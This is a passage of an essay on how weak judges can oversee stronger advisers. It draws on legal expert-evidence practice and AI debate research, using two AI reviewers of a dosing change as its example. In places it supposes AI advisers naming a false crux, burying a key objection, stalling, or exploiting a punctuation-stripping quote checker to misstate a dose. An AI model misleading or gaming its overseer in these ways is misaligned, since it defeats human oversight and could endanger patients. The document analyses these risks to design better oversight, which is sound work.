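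Where the economists broadly agreed, people who had read the two comments perceived less agreement and were less likely to find it sufficient to guide government policy. The comments made little difference on statements that divided the economists. The effect was modest, and the comments made no statistically significant difference when Koehler asked how many of 20 further economists would agree. Still, participants had the correct percentages in front of them, so the comments should not have mattered.

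A debate always gives the judge one adviser per side, whether other competent advisers would split evenly or 93 to 2. Telling the judge how they would split may help. Northwestern University's *The Dangers of Balanced Climate Change Reporting* describes research on climate coverage in which a statement emphasising the expert consensus reduced the weight readers gave to climate change deniers. Koehler's results suggest that such a statement will not completely remove the distortion.

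Agreement can distort a judge's view as well. In another of Koehler's experiments, people saw how many critics had liked or disliked each of ten films. Those who saw only the counts rated the critics' agreement 3.6 on average. Reading the best and worst review of each film lowered this to 2.5, while reading two middling reviews raised it to 4.5. So two advisers who agree may make a question look more settled than it is to anyone who relies on their joint brief.

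False balance also matters less when the judge can check the disputed claim. The official needs to know whether the new routine loses the decimal point, and can have someone test that without knowing how many reviewers think it does.

### Attention spent on settled points

The claim that contests waste the judge's attention rests mostly on complaints from practitioners. Judicature (2020), on sports arbitration, calls expert evidence expensive and often inefficient when experts testify one after another under cross-examination. New Law Journal criticizes lawyers who take experts through the "mind-numbing minutiae" of their reports.

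Irrelevant material takes up time and may also lead a judge to give less weight to what is relevant. Koehler cites experiments in which uninformative details weakened the effect of informative ones on people's judgements, although his own film experiments gave little sign of this.

The advocate can answer that a good debate also narrows the dispute, as when Irving and colleagues' debaters reduce a disagreement about a photograph to one pixel. Questioning an expert's assumptions one by one can also expose a mistake that both sides had taken for granted. A judge who hears only about the points still in dispute has no occasion to ask about that shared assumption.

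### Looking for the crux

Mediators help the parties to a dispute reach agreement and do not rule between them. They ask what the disagreement depends on, encourage each side to concede valid points, and try to narrow the dispute. Jiang and colleagues modelled Disagreement Resolution on this practice. *Double Crux*, which the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) teaches at its reasoning workshops, is a version for two people without a mediator.

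Suppose one person believes a claim $A$ and another rejects it. They look for a second claim $B$ on which they also disagree, and which matters to both in the same way: the first person would give up $A$ if $B$ turned out to be false, and the second would accept $A$ if $B$ turned out to be true. They then agree that

$$B \Rightarrow A \quad\text{and}\quad \neg B \Rightarrow \neg A.$$

The two now agree on what would settle $A$, though they have not settled it yet. If $B$ is hard to check, they look for a claim $C$ that $B$ depends on, and so on until they reach something they can look up or test.

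The dosing reviewers would first turn their disagreement into a concrete question, such as whether hospitals should install the new routine this month. Each then lists separately what would change its mind, so that neither simply reacts to the other's reasons. Both lists mention the pharmacy imports, and the reviewers take as $B$ the claim that every imported dose passes through the ward form, which adds the missing zero.

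Before relying on $B$, each reviewer imagines learning that it was wrong about $B$. The reviewer in favour may find that it would still recommend approval, because a nurse confirms every dose on screen. In that case $B$ is not its crux, and the two must keep looking, perhaps at whether nurses notice a tenfold error. If both would change their recommendations, they can test $B$ by sending an order for ".5 units" from the pharmacy's system to a test pump and seeing what appears.

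With this method, the reviewer against can admit that the old routine delays doses, and the reviewer in favour can admit that no test covers a missing zero. In a debate, either admission would help the opponent. CFAR's main argument for the method is that people know best what their beliefs depend on, but a contest rewards them for hiding it. Each side then has to guess what would change the other's mind, and may spend a long time proving something that wouldn't.

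CFAR offers little evidence that the method works. It calls its guide a "folk recipe" and asks readers for anecdotes about their own attempts. It also admits that some beliefs have no single crux, because a person may have eight reasons for a belief, any five of which would be enough. A commenter on *Double Crux* on the forum LessWrong suspected that the method works mainly because people stop trying to win, and that finding the crux helps little. If so, how developers reward the advisers would matter more than the procedure the advisers follow.

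The method also requires good faith. An adviser that still wants to win can name a false crux. The reviewer in favour could leave out the imports and say that everything depends on whether the ward form adds the zero, already knowing that it does. If the other reviewer didn't know about the imports, the official would receive a joint brief with a genuine test result, and the pump could still turn half a unit into five.

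## The case for agreeing first and arguing over the rest

The third position uses each method for a different part of the question. The advisers first stipulate the facts that neither seriously doubts, then argue about the rest before the judge. People who favour this order think that a weak judge mostly adds mistakes when it rules on points its advisers already agree on, but they still want an opponent to contest everything else.

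Suppose a verdict depends on ten facts, and the judge gets each one wrong 10% of the time after hearing both sides. If its mistakes are independent, it gets all ten right in only 35% of cases. Now suppose the advisers agree on eight of the facts beforehand, and 1% of those are false. The judge then gets all ten right in about 75% of cases. But if 10% of the agreed facts are false, the figure drops back to 35%. So agreeing on a fact beforehand helps only if the advisers are less likely to share a mistake about it than the judge is to make one. AI advisers may not meet that condition, because Gorbett and colleagues found that two models often accept the same false claim.

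Opponents in a debate can also agree on points without a separate stage for doing so, but they have little reason to concede anything. Some courts deal with this by making agreement a duty.

### A duty to agree in the US Tax Court

The US Tax Court, which hears disputes between taxpayers and the Internal Revenue Service, calls stipulation "the bedrock of Tax Court practice" in *Ratke v. Comm'r*. The court's *Rule 91. Stipulations for Trial* requires the parties to stipulate every relevant, unprivileged matter on which they can or fairly should agree. The duty covers opinions and the application of law to facts, whichever side has the burden of proof. A party may record an objection that a true fact is irrelevant, but may not refuse to stipulate it for that reason. Under such a rule, the reviewer in favour of the dosing change could not keep the gap in the tests out of the agreed text by calling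 it unimportant.

If one party refuses, the other can file a motion at least 45 days before the court is due to call the case. The motion must list each fact in a numbered paragraph, propose exact wording, give the evidence for each fact, and show that the refusing party has had access to that evidence. The court then normally orders the refusing party to explain why the facts should not be treated as admitted.

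The refusing party must answer item by item within 20 days, stating what it admits, what it disputes and on what evidence, and any rewording it would accept. If it gives no answer or an evasive one, the court deems the fact stipulated. Procedurally Taxing, a blog on tax procedure, warns of "the danger of deemed stipulations", since a taxpayer who misses the deadline can lose a point that evidence would have won. If the answer shows a genuine dispute, the court leaves the fact for trial. It does not weigh the two sides' evidence at this stage unless some of it is "patently incredible".

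A stipulation is hard to undo. Unless the parties agree otherwise, the court treats it as a conclusive admission and lets a party qualify, change or contradict it only if justice requires. The parties can note objections in the stipulation or raise them when the trial begins, but after that they need good cause. The admission has no effect in any other case.

These rules work well when only one side wants to leave a fact out, because the other side can force it to accept the fact or give reasons. They do much less about a fact that both sides prefer to leave out, because neither has a motive to file the motion, even though the duty to stipulate covers that fact too.

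### Opposing experts who write a joint statement

In the Tax Court, the parties themselves agree, and their agreement binds them. In English civil courts, a judge can instead order the parties' experts to discuss the case and, where possible, reach an agreed opinion, under Rule 35.12 of the Civil Procedure Rules. The judge can also order the experts to write a statement that lists the issues on which they agree and disagree and summarizes their reasons for disagreeing.

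The Ministry of Justice's *Practice Direction 35*, which supplements the rule, also requires the statement to cover any further material issues that nobody has raised, and how far the experts agree on them. This gives the court some protection against both sides leaving out the same issue, provided that the experts take seriously their duty to help the court, which overrides their duty to the client.

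The experts' conversation stays confidential at trial unless the parties agree otherwise, but the statement goes to the court. In *Aird & Anor v Prime Meridian Ltd* (2006), a dispute between homeowners and their architects, the Court of Appeal described this as a balance between letting the experts talk freely and giving the court something it can use. The experts' agreement binds the parties only if they expressly accept it. It does not bind the court, though the court will probably follow it. Confidentiality makes it easier for the experts to concede a point, but it also prevents the judge from finding out why they dropped it.

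Several rules are meant to keep the clients out of the drafting. Lawyers normally may not attend the experts' discussion, and the experts don't need anyone's permission to sign the statement. An expert who significantly changes an opinion must explain the change in the statement. The parties can still influence the agenda, and St John's Chambers' *Part 35 and the Experts’ Joint Statement* (2019) warns that setting it can become "a proxy war".

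Lawyers have also broken these rules outright. In *Patricia Andrews and Ors v Kronospan Limited* (2022), 159 residents of the Welsh town of Chirk were suing a wood-processing company over dust, noise and smells. Their dust expert repeatedly sent drafts of the joint statement to their solicitors, and neither the opposing expert nor the company's solicitors knew. The residents' solicitors made 68 comments, mostly about typing errors and formatting, but at least 16 were about the content. The High Court withdrew the residents' permission to rely on the expert, whose fees had by then passed £250,000, according to Crown Office Chambers' *A cautionary tale* (2022). A developer could interfere in much the same way by changing an AI reviewer's instructions between drafts, so the official would want a record of those instructions.

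A signature can also misrepresent what an expert thinks. In *Jones v Kaney* (2011), a man hit by a car had claimed damages, and his own psychologist had diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder. She then signed a joint statement with the driver's expert, which recorded her as agreeing that the man had not had the disorder and had been deceitful. He settled for much less than he might have otherwise, and sued her for negligence. According to the law firm Fenwick Elliott (2011), the psychologist had told his solicitors that the opposing expert drafted the statement and that it did not reflect their telephone conversation. She had not seen the other expert's report when they spoke, and had felt some pressure to agree. The UK Supreme Court decided that experts could be sued for such mistakes, but did not decide whether she had been negligent. By her own account, though, she signed a statement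 she did not agree with, and a judge could not have known that from reading it.

Sometimes the experts cannot agree on anything. The two dust experts in the Chirk case disagreed about their method, how to collect the data and which laboratory should analyse it. More than three years after the court allowed expert evidence on dust analysis, they still had no joint statement. The Academy of Experts' *Trebor Bassett Holdings Limited* describes a case in which the experts fell out and wrote nothing, to the judge's annoyance. If one AI reviewer gained from delay, it could obstruct the first stage in the same way. The Tax Court's deadlines and penalty for silence would make that harder.

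An agreement is easier to correct in England than in the Tax Court. An expert who notices a mistake in a joint statement should send a supplementary letter at once and explain how the mistake happened, according to the Expert Witness Institute's *Podcast Episode 32*.

### Questioning the experts together

In *concurrent evidence*, which lawyers call "hot-tubbing", opposing experts testify together about what they still dispute. The practice comes from Australia, where the experts often meet and write a joint report before the trial, as the Civil Jury Project's *Concurrent Expert Evidence in the United States* explains. In the English version, the disagreements in the joint statement form the agenda. On each item, the judge asks the experts for their views in turn and may invite one to comment on the other's answer or question the other directly. The lawyers then ask their own questions. Finally,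 the judge may summarise the two positions and ask the experts to correct the summary, so that they can catch a misunderstanding before it affects the verdict.

The Civil Justice Council, a public body that reviews the civil courts of England and Wales, surveyed 14 judges, 33 lawyers and 51 expert witnesses for *Concurrent Expert Evidence and ‘Hot-Tubbing’ in English Litigation since the ‘Jackson Reforms’* (2016). The table shows how many thought concurrent evidence achieved each aim better than other methods.

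| Aim | Judges | Lawyers | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saving hearing time | 6 of 6 | 56% | 73% |
| Saving the parties money | 2 of 6 | 28% | 45% |
| Improving the quality of the evidence | 5 of 6 | 84% | 60% |
| Helping the court decide disputed issues | 6 of 6 | 94% | 71% |

The figures for judges come from only six people, because seven of the 14 had never ordered concurrent evidence and another did not answer these questions. Most of the lawyers knew the method from arbitration, not from court. About a quarter of the lawyers and experts said the experts also went through a full cross-examination, so many respondents were rating a mixture of methods. The survey measured opinions, and nobody checked whether the courts reached better decisions. The experts were almost evenly split on whether the method made their evidence more neutral (44% said yes and 42% no).

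The evidence for shorter hearings is more concrete. In one family case from 2011, a judge heard in four hours what he had expected to take two days. But the judge must know the material well enough to lead the questioning, so some of the work moves from the hearing to the preparation. This is a serious drawback for a judge chosen because it knows less than the advisers. One judge in the survey thought the method would be very dangerous in cases about cutting-edge science, engineering or medicine.

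The Civil Justice Council also found a problem with using experts' agreement to limit argument. One lawyer described a judge who refused to allow cross-examination on issues where he thought the experts' joint report showed agreement. The Council warned that the experts may not really have agreed, and that a party who cannot test the apparent agreement may suffer badly. It proposed letting lawyers ask about anything the judge's questions had left out, and the current Practice Direction includes this.

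Experiments in the United States have tested some of the claims for concurrent evidence. In the one by Perillo and colleagues, the experts who wrote a joint report also testified together. This did not bring them closer either, and their testimony barely differed from that of experts who testified separately. The researchers summarise two companion experiments, on jurors and lawyers, in a project report on the grants database Grantome.

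In the experiment on jurors, members of the public watched a one-hour re-enactment of a robbery trial in which the defendant pleaded insanity. The researchers varied the strength of the evidence, the experts' credentials, the difficulty of their language and whether they testified separately or together. When the experts testified separately, jurors tended to side with the one with better credentials, however strong the evidence was. When they testified together, credentials made no difference, and jurors responded to the strength of the evidence.

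This is the most encouraging result for the third position, because the concurrent procedure included stipulating whatever the experts agreed on. But Krauss, Gongola and colleagues (2018), in *Mental state at time of offense in the hot tub*, found less benefit in another insanity case. Among 150 people called for jury service, concurrent testimony did not improve comprehension or, apparently, the verdicts, which depended much more on participants' existing views of the insanity defence. Concurrent testimony did make the experts who favoured the defence seem more credible.

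In the experiment on lawyers, requiring experts to testify together did not lead lawyers to hire less partisan ones. Lawyers rated strongly biased experts as the most desirable under both procedures, although 56% chose a highly credible expert with little bias. So concurrent evidence may make jurors less impressed by credentials, but there is little sign that it changes which experts testify or what they believe.

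### Quotations that a program has checked

Some AI debates also start from common ground, though no adviser has to consent to it. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), two models debate a question about a story that they can read and the judge cannot. They support their arguments with quotations, and a program marks each quotation as verified if its words match the story. The debaters can argue about what a passage means or why it matters, but neither can gain much by inventing one.

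The judge's instructions in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) explain that verified quotations match the article exactly and that the judge should not trust any other quotations, including words in ordinary quotation marks. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) uses a similar system, with a label for invented quotations. A judge can still misjudge an argument built on genuine quotations, so whether these debates make judges more accurate is a separate question.

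A program that checks quotations has one clear advantage over a joint brief, because either debater can show the judge any sentence from the source without the other's agreement. However, the program only confirms that the words are in the source, not that the source is right or that the next sentence leaves their meaning unchanged. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) describes an answer whose error becomes visible only when compared with a source passage that the AI judge had not seen. In a debate, the opponent has to find and quote that passage.

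The matching rule also has to suit the subject. The program in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* removes punctuation before comparing texts, which does little harm with stories. In the dosing review, however, it would make ".5 units" and "5 units" identical, so a reviewer could misquote a dose by a factor of ten and still have the quotation marked as verified.

### The dosing change in two stages

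The following procedure applies these ideas to the two dosing reviewers. It is an illustration, not a tested protocol.

Each reviewer first examines the change alone and sends the official a list of factual statements, with the evidence for each. Neither sees the other's list until both have finished. This prevents one reviewer from talking the other out of a point before the official hears of it, and it avoids the situation in *Jones v Kaney*, where one expert drafted for both. The official pays for two full examinations. The reviewers can still make the same error, and if both deliberately leave out the pharmacy imports, no later step is likely to reveal the omission.

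The reviewers then exchange lists and answer each statement separately. They can accept it, propose other wording or refuse it with reasons and evidence. As in the Tax Court, they cannot refuse a true statement because they consider it irrelevant, and an evasive answer counts as acceptance. The official might then see this:

| Statement | Reviewer in favour | Reviewer against | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
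| The new routine reads ".5 units" as 5 units. | Accepts | Proposes | Agreed |
| The old routine has delayed doses. | Proposes | Accepts | Agreed |
| The ward form adds a missing zero. | Proposes | Accepts | Agreed |
| No existing test uses a dose without a leading zero. | Accepts, but calls it irrelevant because of the ward form | Proposes | Agreed, with objection |
| Doses from the pharmacy's system bypass the ward form. | Refuses: the design document shows every order passing through it | Proposes | Disputed |
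| The nurse's check on screen would catch a tenfold error. | Proposes | Refuses: nobody has tested this on a busy ward | Disputed |

When reviewers answer one statement at a time, it is harder for either to withhold its signature from the whole text until the other drops an inconvenient sentence. Both can also object to slanted wording, such as "a formatting discrepancy". But a list of separate facts does not show how they fit together, so the official still has to work out that the ward form matters only for doses that pass through it.

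The official receives both the accepted and the refused statements, together with the reasons, so a reviewer cannot remove a statement by disputing it, as it could in the original joint brief. However, the document is longer, and a reviewer could hide one important refusal among two hundred trivial ones. The official could limit each reviewer to its twenty most important statements, but this could exclude another statement that matters.

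The reviewers then argue only about the two disputed statements. A trial order sent from the pharmacy's system to a test pump can settle the first, but the question about nurses is harder. The official can summarise each side's case and ask both reviewers to correct the summary, as English judges do with experts, but may still be swayed by the more fluent reviewer. The reviewers have already agreed on the easier questions, so the official may well make more mistakes per question here than in a debate about everything. The 10% error rate in the earlier calculation could therefore be too low for the disputed statements.

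Finally, either reviewer or the official can reopen an agreed fact by producing new evidence. Suppose the technician who sets up the pump test also types ".5" into the ward form, and the form passes it on without adding a zero. Both reviewers had relied on the same outdated manual. The third statement in the table turns out to be false, and so does the reason for calling the missing test irrelevant. Whoever reopens the fact has to explain what was wrong, which leaves a record of the mistake.

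Reopening an agreed fact protects against a shared error only if somebody finds the evidence. The official could improve the odds by testing some agreed facts at random, but if one of four agreed facts is false, a single test would find it only a quarter of the time. A losing reviewer can also use reopening to delay the decision, and requiring new evidence only partly limits this.

The Tax Court can reasonably make its stipulations hard to undo, because the parties who agree to a false fact mostly bear the consequences themselves. In the dosing case, the consequences would fall on patients, who had no part in the agreement. The official should therefore be more willing than a tax judge to reopen an agreed fact, even if that means more delays.

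## What court-appointed experts have and have not achieved

Advisers who agree on some facts and argue about the rest still each have a side, so a fact that helps neither side may never come up. The judge can turn to a *neutral expert*, chosen by the court or by both parties together. The dosing official, for example, could bring in a third reviewer that gains nothing from either verdict. This helps only if such a reviewer exists. The official also has to keep checking the reviewer's work after everyone starts calling it neutral.

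In *Expert Evidence*, the law professor Samuel Gross (1991) traces complaints about hired experts back to 1848 and finds that reformers usually propose neutral experts, but little changes. The two sides called opposing experts from the same general field in 57% of the 529 civil trials Gross examined, all of which ended in jury verdicts in California in 1985 and 1986. Gross concludes that neutral experts have repeatedly failed in formal litigation, although they work reasonably well in some administrative settings.

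### How an American judge appoints an expert

Under Rule 706 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a federal judge may appoint an expert the parties have agreed on or one the judge has chosen alone. The expert must consent. The judge explains the expert's duties either in writing, with a copy in the court's file, or at a conference that the parties can attend.

A court-appointed expert must tell the parties about any findings. Either party can then question the expert under oath before the trial (a deposition) and can call the expert to testify. Either party may cross-examine the expert, even the party that called the expert. The parties can still bring their own experts.

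In most civil cases the parties pay the expert, in shares the judge sets, and the judge can later charge the cost to the loser. A party may therefore have to pay for testimony that ruins its case. Public money covers the expert's fee in criminal cases and in disputes over compensation for land that the government takes. The judge also decides whether to tell the jury that the court chose the expert.

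On paper, then, the judge gets a neutral source and keeps the adversarial check on it.

### Why so few judges have done it

Joe Cecil and Thomas Willging of the Federal Judicial Center, the federal courts' research and education agency, surveyed all 537 active federal trial judges for *Court-Appointed Experts* (1993), and 431 replied. Only 86 of them (20%) had ever appointed an expert under Rule 706, and about half of those had done so just once. Yet 87% of the judges who answered a question about whether such experts could help thought they could in at least some cases.

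The researchers asked 81 judges why appointments were so rare. Some gave more than one reason.

| Reason | Judges |
|---|---|
| Few cases need such unusual help | 50 |
| Respect for the adversarial system | 39 |
| A suitable neutral expert is hard to find | 14 |
| Paying the expert is difficult | 14 |
| Judges notice the need too late | 13 |
| Judges do not know the procedure | 11 |

One judge objected that "to appoint an expert is to decide the case".

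Of 66 judges who had appointed an expert, only six said that a neutral one had been hard to find. That figure understates the difficulty because it leaves out judges who looked and gave up. One of those judges had found that every expert in the field had ties to government or industry, the two parties to the dispute.

In 41 of the 66 appointments the parties suggested nobody, and in 29 of those 41 the judge relied on personal or professional contacts to find an expert. Some judges appointed friends or former law clerks. An expert found this way may have no stake in the lawsuit but still take one side in the scientific dispute behind it. Cecil and Willging found no sign that relying on contacts had done harm, but they were asking the judges who had chosen the experts.

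In the survey's best-known result, 51 of 58 judges said that the disputed issue was resolved in line with the expert's advice, and only two said that it was not. This agreement may not reflect deference alone, since 21 of the 51 volunteered that the expert's opinion had not been the only factor, or even the main one. Judges also tended to appoint an expert when the parties' experts contradicted each other on nearly everything or when one side had no credible expert, and in those situations almost any competent opinion will be decisive.

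Some agreement would occur even if the judge ignored the expert. Suppose a question has two possible answers, the expert is right 90% of the time and the judge 80%, and their errors are independent. The two would then agree in 74% of cases ($0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.2$). The 88% in the survey is higher, but not by enough to show that judges had stopped forming their own views.

Other parts of the interviews show signs of weak checking. Fifteen of the 20 judges whose expert had testified said explicitly that a party had cross-examined the expert, but none suggested that the questioning had unsettled anyone. One judge described the expert as "probably the most wonderful man I ever met". In another case, a court-appointed doctor examined a large number of workers who were claiming damages over their working conditions. The juries followed the doctor's finding on every worker, sometimes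 for the worker and sometimes for the defendant. They may have been right each time, but by always following the doctor they would have repeated any mistakes the doctor made.

A neutral expert can recommend tests to a judge as well as give an opinion. In one case, eminent experts disagreed bitterly about whether the site of a planned school for children with multiple handicaps lay on an earthquake fault. The court's expert recommended specific tests, the judge ordered them, and the results ruled out the danger. The dosing official could ask a third reviewer which test would settle the dispute about pharmacy imports. The official would then depend much less on whether that reviewer was neutral.

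Even the prospect of a court-appointed expert can help. About a third of the judges who had made a single appointment had also threatened to appoint an expert to encourage a settlement. One judge who had never appointed an expert reported that when he raised the possibility, lawyers either settled or toned down their own expert's position.

### Four scientists and 27,000 lawsuits

In the 1990s, thousands of American women sued the makers of silicone gel breast implants, claiming that the silicone had caused connective tissue and immune system diseases. Judge Sam Pointer in Alabama oversaw the pretrial stages of the federal cases, which numbered more than 27,000 by October 1999. He appointed a panel of four scientists under Rule 706. *Neutral Science Panels* (Hooper, Cecil and Willging, 2001) describes how the panel worked.

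Each side's view of a neutral panel depended on what it expected to gain. One of the defendants had proposed such a panel in 1994, but Pointer declined because he expected it to be expensive and thought the science would soon move on. In 1996, judges in New York and Oregon began to recruit experts of their own. The plaintiffs' lawyers then asked Pointer for a national panel, and the manufacturers opposed it. The plaintiffs' lawyers, one of whom called the national panel "our last chance to keep the right to jury trials alive", feared that the manufacturers would overwhelm local lawyers in one court after another.

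A six-member committee looked for an immunologist, an epidemiologist, a rheumatologist and a toxicologist. It passed over researchers who had studied the effects of breast implants, because choosing someone with a stated position might seem to prejudge the issue. The scientists it found were therefore open-minded but had to learn the subject from the beginning. The parties sent them more than 2,000 documents.

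The judge in Oregon, Robert Jones, faced the same trade-off. A prominent local rheumatologist had written in a newspaper that implants did not cause connective tissue disease, and most other rheumatologists in the state had endorsed the statement, which ruled them all out. The scientist who recruited the experts was Jones's first cousin, but the lawyers did not object to his appointment.

Pointer asked his panel whether the scientific literature gave a basis for concluding that the implants caused the diseases. He also asked whether reasonable scientists might disagree with the panel's conclusions. The second question is worth asking any neutral expert, because a single account can otherwise make a divided field look united.

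The panel reported in November 1998, with one chapter by each member. The toxicologist concluded that silicone implants had not made autoimmune disease more common or more severe in animal studies. The epidemiologist found no association between the implants and any of the connective tissue diseases. The immunologist saw no evidence of a general abnormality in the immune cells of women with implants, and the rheumatologist noted that many of the reported complaints are common in the general population. Both criticised the quality of many studies. An independent review for the Institute of Medicine in 1999 reached conclusions consistent with the panel's, which is good evidence that the panel read the literature correctly.

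The panel's effect on the litigation is less clear. Pointer thought the report had lowered settlements, because claims about these diseases had dropped out of the negotiations. Other judges cited it, along with other reports, when excluding testimony that linked implants to disease. But cases had been settling at about the same rate all along. The panel's main product was supposed to be videotaped testimony for trials around the country, but lawyers were still editing the tapes in March 2001, when few cases remained.

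The panel took three years and cost almost $1 million, plus more than $1 million for its members' lawyers. Jones's panel in Oregon took about four months and cost $76,000. Its members advised the judge directly and did not testify at a trial. Three of the four found little support for the plaintiffs' experts. The epidemiologist generally thought that the plaintiffs' epidemiologists had reasoned in an accepted way, but Jones did not simply defer to his advisers and excluded that testimony on other grounds.

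The national panel also showed how hard it is to certify that someone is neutral. The selection committee spent about half its time on conflicts of interest, and each scientist filled in a screening form. In early 1999, the plaintiffs' lawyers questioned the panel members under oath, followed up a lead, and discovered that one member had raised money from the manufacturers for a medical conference unrelated to implants. The member had disclosed $5,000 from one manufacturer but not $500 from another, which had also paid the member $750 for attending a half-day meeting. A statistician on the member's team, whom nobody had screened, was doing work funded by a foreign subsidiary of that second company.

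The plaintiffs asked Pointer to remove the whole panel and withdraw its report. He refused. Under the form, members were to report new conflicts to the selection committee, which no longer existed, and Pointer had deliberately left members free to deal with the companies on other matters. He thought a ban on such contacts would have excluded many of the best-qualified academics. He found the member's work unbiased, but he accepted that there was arguably an appearance of bias and let the plaintiffs cross-examine the member about it at length.

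Given the small sums and the later review by the Institute of Medicine, Pointer's decision looks sound. But he learned of the payments only because a party with something to gain went looking for them. The scientists disliked this scrutiny. One thought their report should be judged on its scientific merit, and the member concerned threatened to resign if the lawyers asked about conflicts. Pointer described a "cultural chasm" between scientists, who criticise the research, and lawyers, who also ask what might have influenced the researcher.

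A judge who relies on AI advisers also needs to ask the lawyers' question. A third AI reviewer might come from the company that wrote the dosing software, or might have learned from the same outdated manual as the first two. A reviewer that learned from that manual could repeat their error even if it had no stake in the verdict and belonged to a different model family.

### One expert for both sides in England

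English courts went further. Lord Woolf, a senior judge who reviewed the civil justice system in the mid-1990s, blamed partisan experts for much of its cost and delay. Lawyers strongly opposed his first proposals for bringing experts under the court's control. In his 1996 final report, he recommended a single expert where the field is well established and the court does not need to hear a range of opinions.

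Since 1999, a judge has been able to order the parties to share a *single joint expert* on an issue. If the parties cannot agree on an expert, the court can choose one from a list they have prepared. Each side can send the expert instructions, with a copy to the other side, and both are normally liable for the fee. Each side can also send the expert written questions about the report.

An expert appointed under Rule 706 usually serves alongside the parties' own experts, whereas a single joint expert usually replaces them. Replacing them saves money but also removes the two people best able to notice a mistake in the joint expert's report.

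In smaller claims, where a second report could cost more than the point is worth, the court normally allows only one expert on each issue. Large commercial cases still usually have opposing experts. The reasons became clear soon after the reform, in *Daniels v Walker* (2000). The two sides had jointly instructed an expert on the care an injured claimant needed, and the defendant then wanted its own report. The Court of Appeal allowed it, in a judgment by Lord Woolf himself. He said that in a substantial case a joint report should be the first step and, hopefully, the last. A party with good reason to doubt the joint report may get a second opinion if enough money is at stake.

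Wealthy parties can also hire private experts to check the joint expert's report and draft questions for the joint expert. The case may then have three paid experts instead of one, or only the richer side may be able to afford its own. The choice of a single expert can also decide the case when competent experts disagree, as they often do about whether a surgeon was negligent. *Practice Direction 35* therefore lists the likely range of opinion among the things a judge should consider before ordering a joint expert.

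### What mock jurors made of a neutral expert

In real cases, it is hard to separate an expert's neutrality from the strength of the evidence. Two experiments tried to do so, and their results seem to conflict.

For *Of Juries and Court-Appointed Experts* (1991), Brekke, Enko and colleagues showed 686 registered voters a videotaped re-enactment of a rape trial. Of these, 540 deliberated as jurors and 146 served as alternates, who did not. The expert testimony concerned either rape trauma syndrome or a polygraph test, was either adversarial or given by a court-appointed expert, and was either one-sided or balanced. These combinations made eight versions of the trial, and a control group saw a ninth with no expert.

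Jurors gave the neutral expert's testimony no more weight than adversarial testimony. They also thought no worse of the trial's fairness or the judge's competence when the court had appointed the expert. However, jurors who had deliberated responded less to the content of the testimony when it came from the neutral expert. They may have examined it less closely, perhaps because nobody had given them a reason to doubt it.

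Cooper and Hall (2000), in *Reaction of mock jurors to testimony of a court appointed expert*, used a civil case about an injury in a car accident. Some mock jurors heard only two medical experts, one hired by each side. Others also heard a third, whom the court had appointed and who supported either the plaintiff or the defendant. The plaintiff was always an individual, but the defendant was sometimes an individual and sometimes a corporation. With a court-appointed expert, there were four combinations:

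| The court's expert supported | Defendant | Did jurors side with the court's expert? |
|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff | Individual | Yes |
| Plaintiff | Corporation | Yes |
| Defendant | Individual | Yes |
| Defendant | Corporation | No |

Cooper and Hall discuss this in terms of mental shortcuts. On that reading, jurors used the court's appointment of an expert as a cue for whom to believe, but did not follow that cue when the expert favoured a company over an injured person.

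Brekke and colleagues compared adversarial with neutral expert testimony, whereas Cooper and Hall added a third expert to a case in which two already disagreed. A third expert breaks the tie even if jurors trust that expert no more than the others. If all three are right 70% of the time and err independently, the two who disagree cancel out, and the side that the third supports is right 70% of the time. Cooper and Hall had no condition in which the third expert came from one of the parties, so they cannot separate the effect of neutrality from that of one side being outnumbered two to one. The subject may matter too, since jurors might defer more readily to a doctor about an injury than to an expert on polygraphs.

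The two results are therefore compatible, since a neutral label may add little weight by itself even if a neutral expert who breaks a deadlock has a great deal of influence. This reading fits the 1993 survey, in which judges mostly appointed experts in deadlocked cases. The finding about content is more worrying for an official with a third reviewer, because someone who pays less attention to what an expert says will also be slower to notice when it is wrong.

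### The missing chapter in the judges' manual

Judges who have to rule on scientific subjects can also get neutral explanations of them from the *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence*, published by the Federal Judicial Center and the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine. The fourth edition appeared on 31 December 2025, with a new chapter on climate science by Jessica Wentz and Radley Horton, both affiliated with climate programmes at Columbia University. At the time, nearly two dozen lawsuits were seeking to make fossil fuel companies pay for the effects of climate change.

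Republican attorneys general complained that the authors had sided with those lawsuits. The Center removed the chapter on 6 February 2026. *National Academies backtracks on disputed climate science chapter, will review process* (Lesley Clark, 2026) instead dates the removal to January. The Academies kept the chapter on their own website. In March, another group of Republican attorneys general asked the Trump administration to revoke federal grants to both institutions. In May, House Republicans objected that scientists "with differing views on climate science" had not reviewed the chapter independently. In July, President Trump ordered officials to examine the Academies' funding.

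On 7 August the Academies took the chapter down as well and announced an independent review of how they had produced it. They said the review concerned their procedures, not the validity of climate science. The review was due by the fall, but the Academies do not appear to have published a result by early December 2026.

The authors denied promoting litigation to advance their political aims. Democratic attorneys general and members of Congress asked the Center to restore the chapter. According to Clark, they argued that it had been peer reviewed, drew on a variety of expert sources and helped courts assess those sources. In their view, partisan officials should have no say in what counts as reliable information.

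The critics' most specific charge is about who wrote the text. Roger Pielke Jr., a longtime critic of how institutions present climate science, says in *“Behind the Scenes” at the National Academies* (2026) that the sections on extreme weather took more than 40% of their text, verbatim or lightly changed, from a 2020 law review article. The article's lead author, Michael Burger, directs a climate law centre at Columbia and is also affiliated with the law firm that represents most of the cities and counties suing the companies. If Pielke is right, judges read a text that came partly from one side's lawyer but carried the name of the country's leading scientific institution, which would be a serious failure of disclosure even if every sentence were true.

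The label also seems to have discouraged checking. Justice Elena Kagan of the Supreme Court wrote the manual's foreword and later testified that she had not read the climate chapter. That is understandable for a long reference book, but a judge who sees her name may assume that another judge has examined the contents.

Nobody had asked the fossil fuel companies or their allies to approve the chapter, so it was never a joint brief, but in practice one side's political allies obtained a veto over it. They got the undisputed science removed along with the disputed parts, without having to show which statements were false. Their success may also encourage further demands. In September, a guest post on Watts Up With That?, a website that opposes mainstream climate science, also called for the removal of the manual's chapter on how science works.

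The Center could have kept the chapter, disclosed the authors' connections and sources, and printed the objections beside the statements they concerned, as in the dosing official's list. That would not have satisfied critics who wanted the chapter removed, and judges would have had to weigh some of the scientific disputes themselves, which the manual is supposed to make easier. But the judges would at least have known what the disputes were about.

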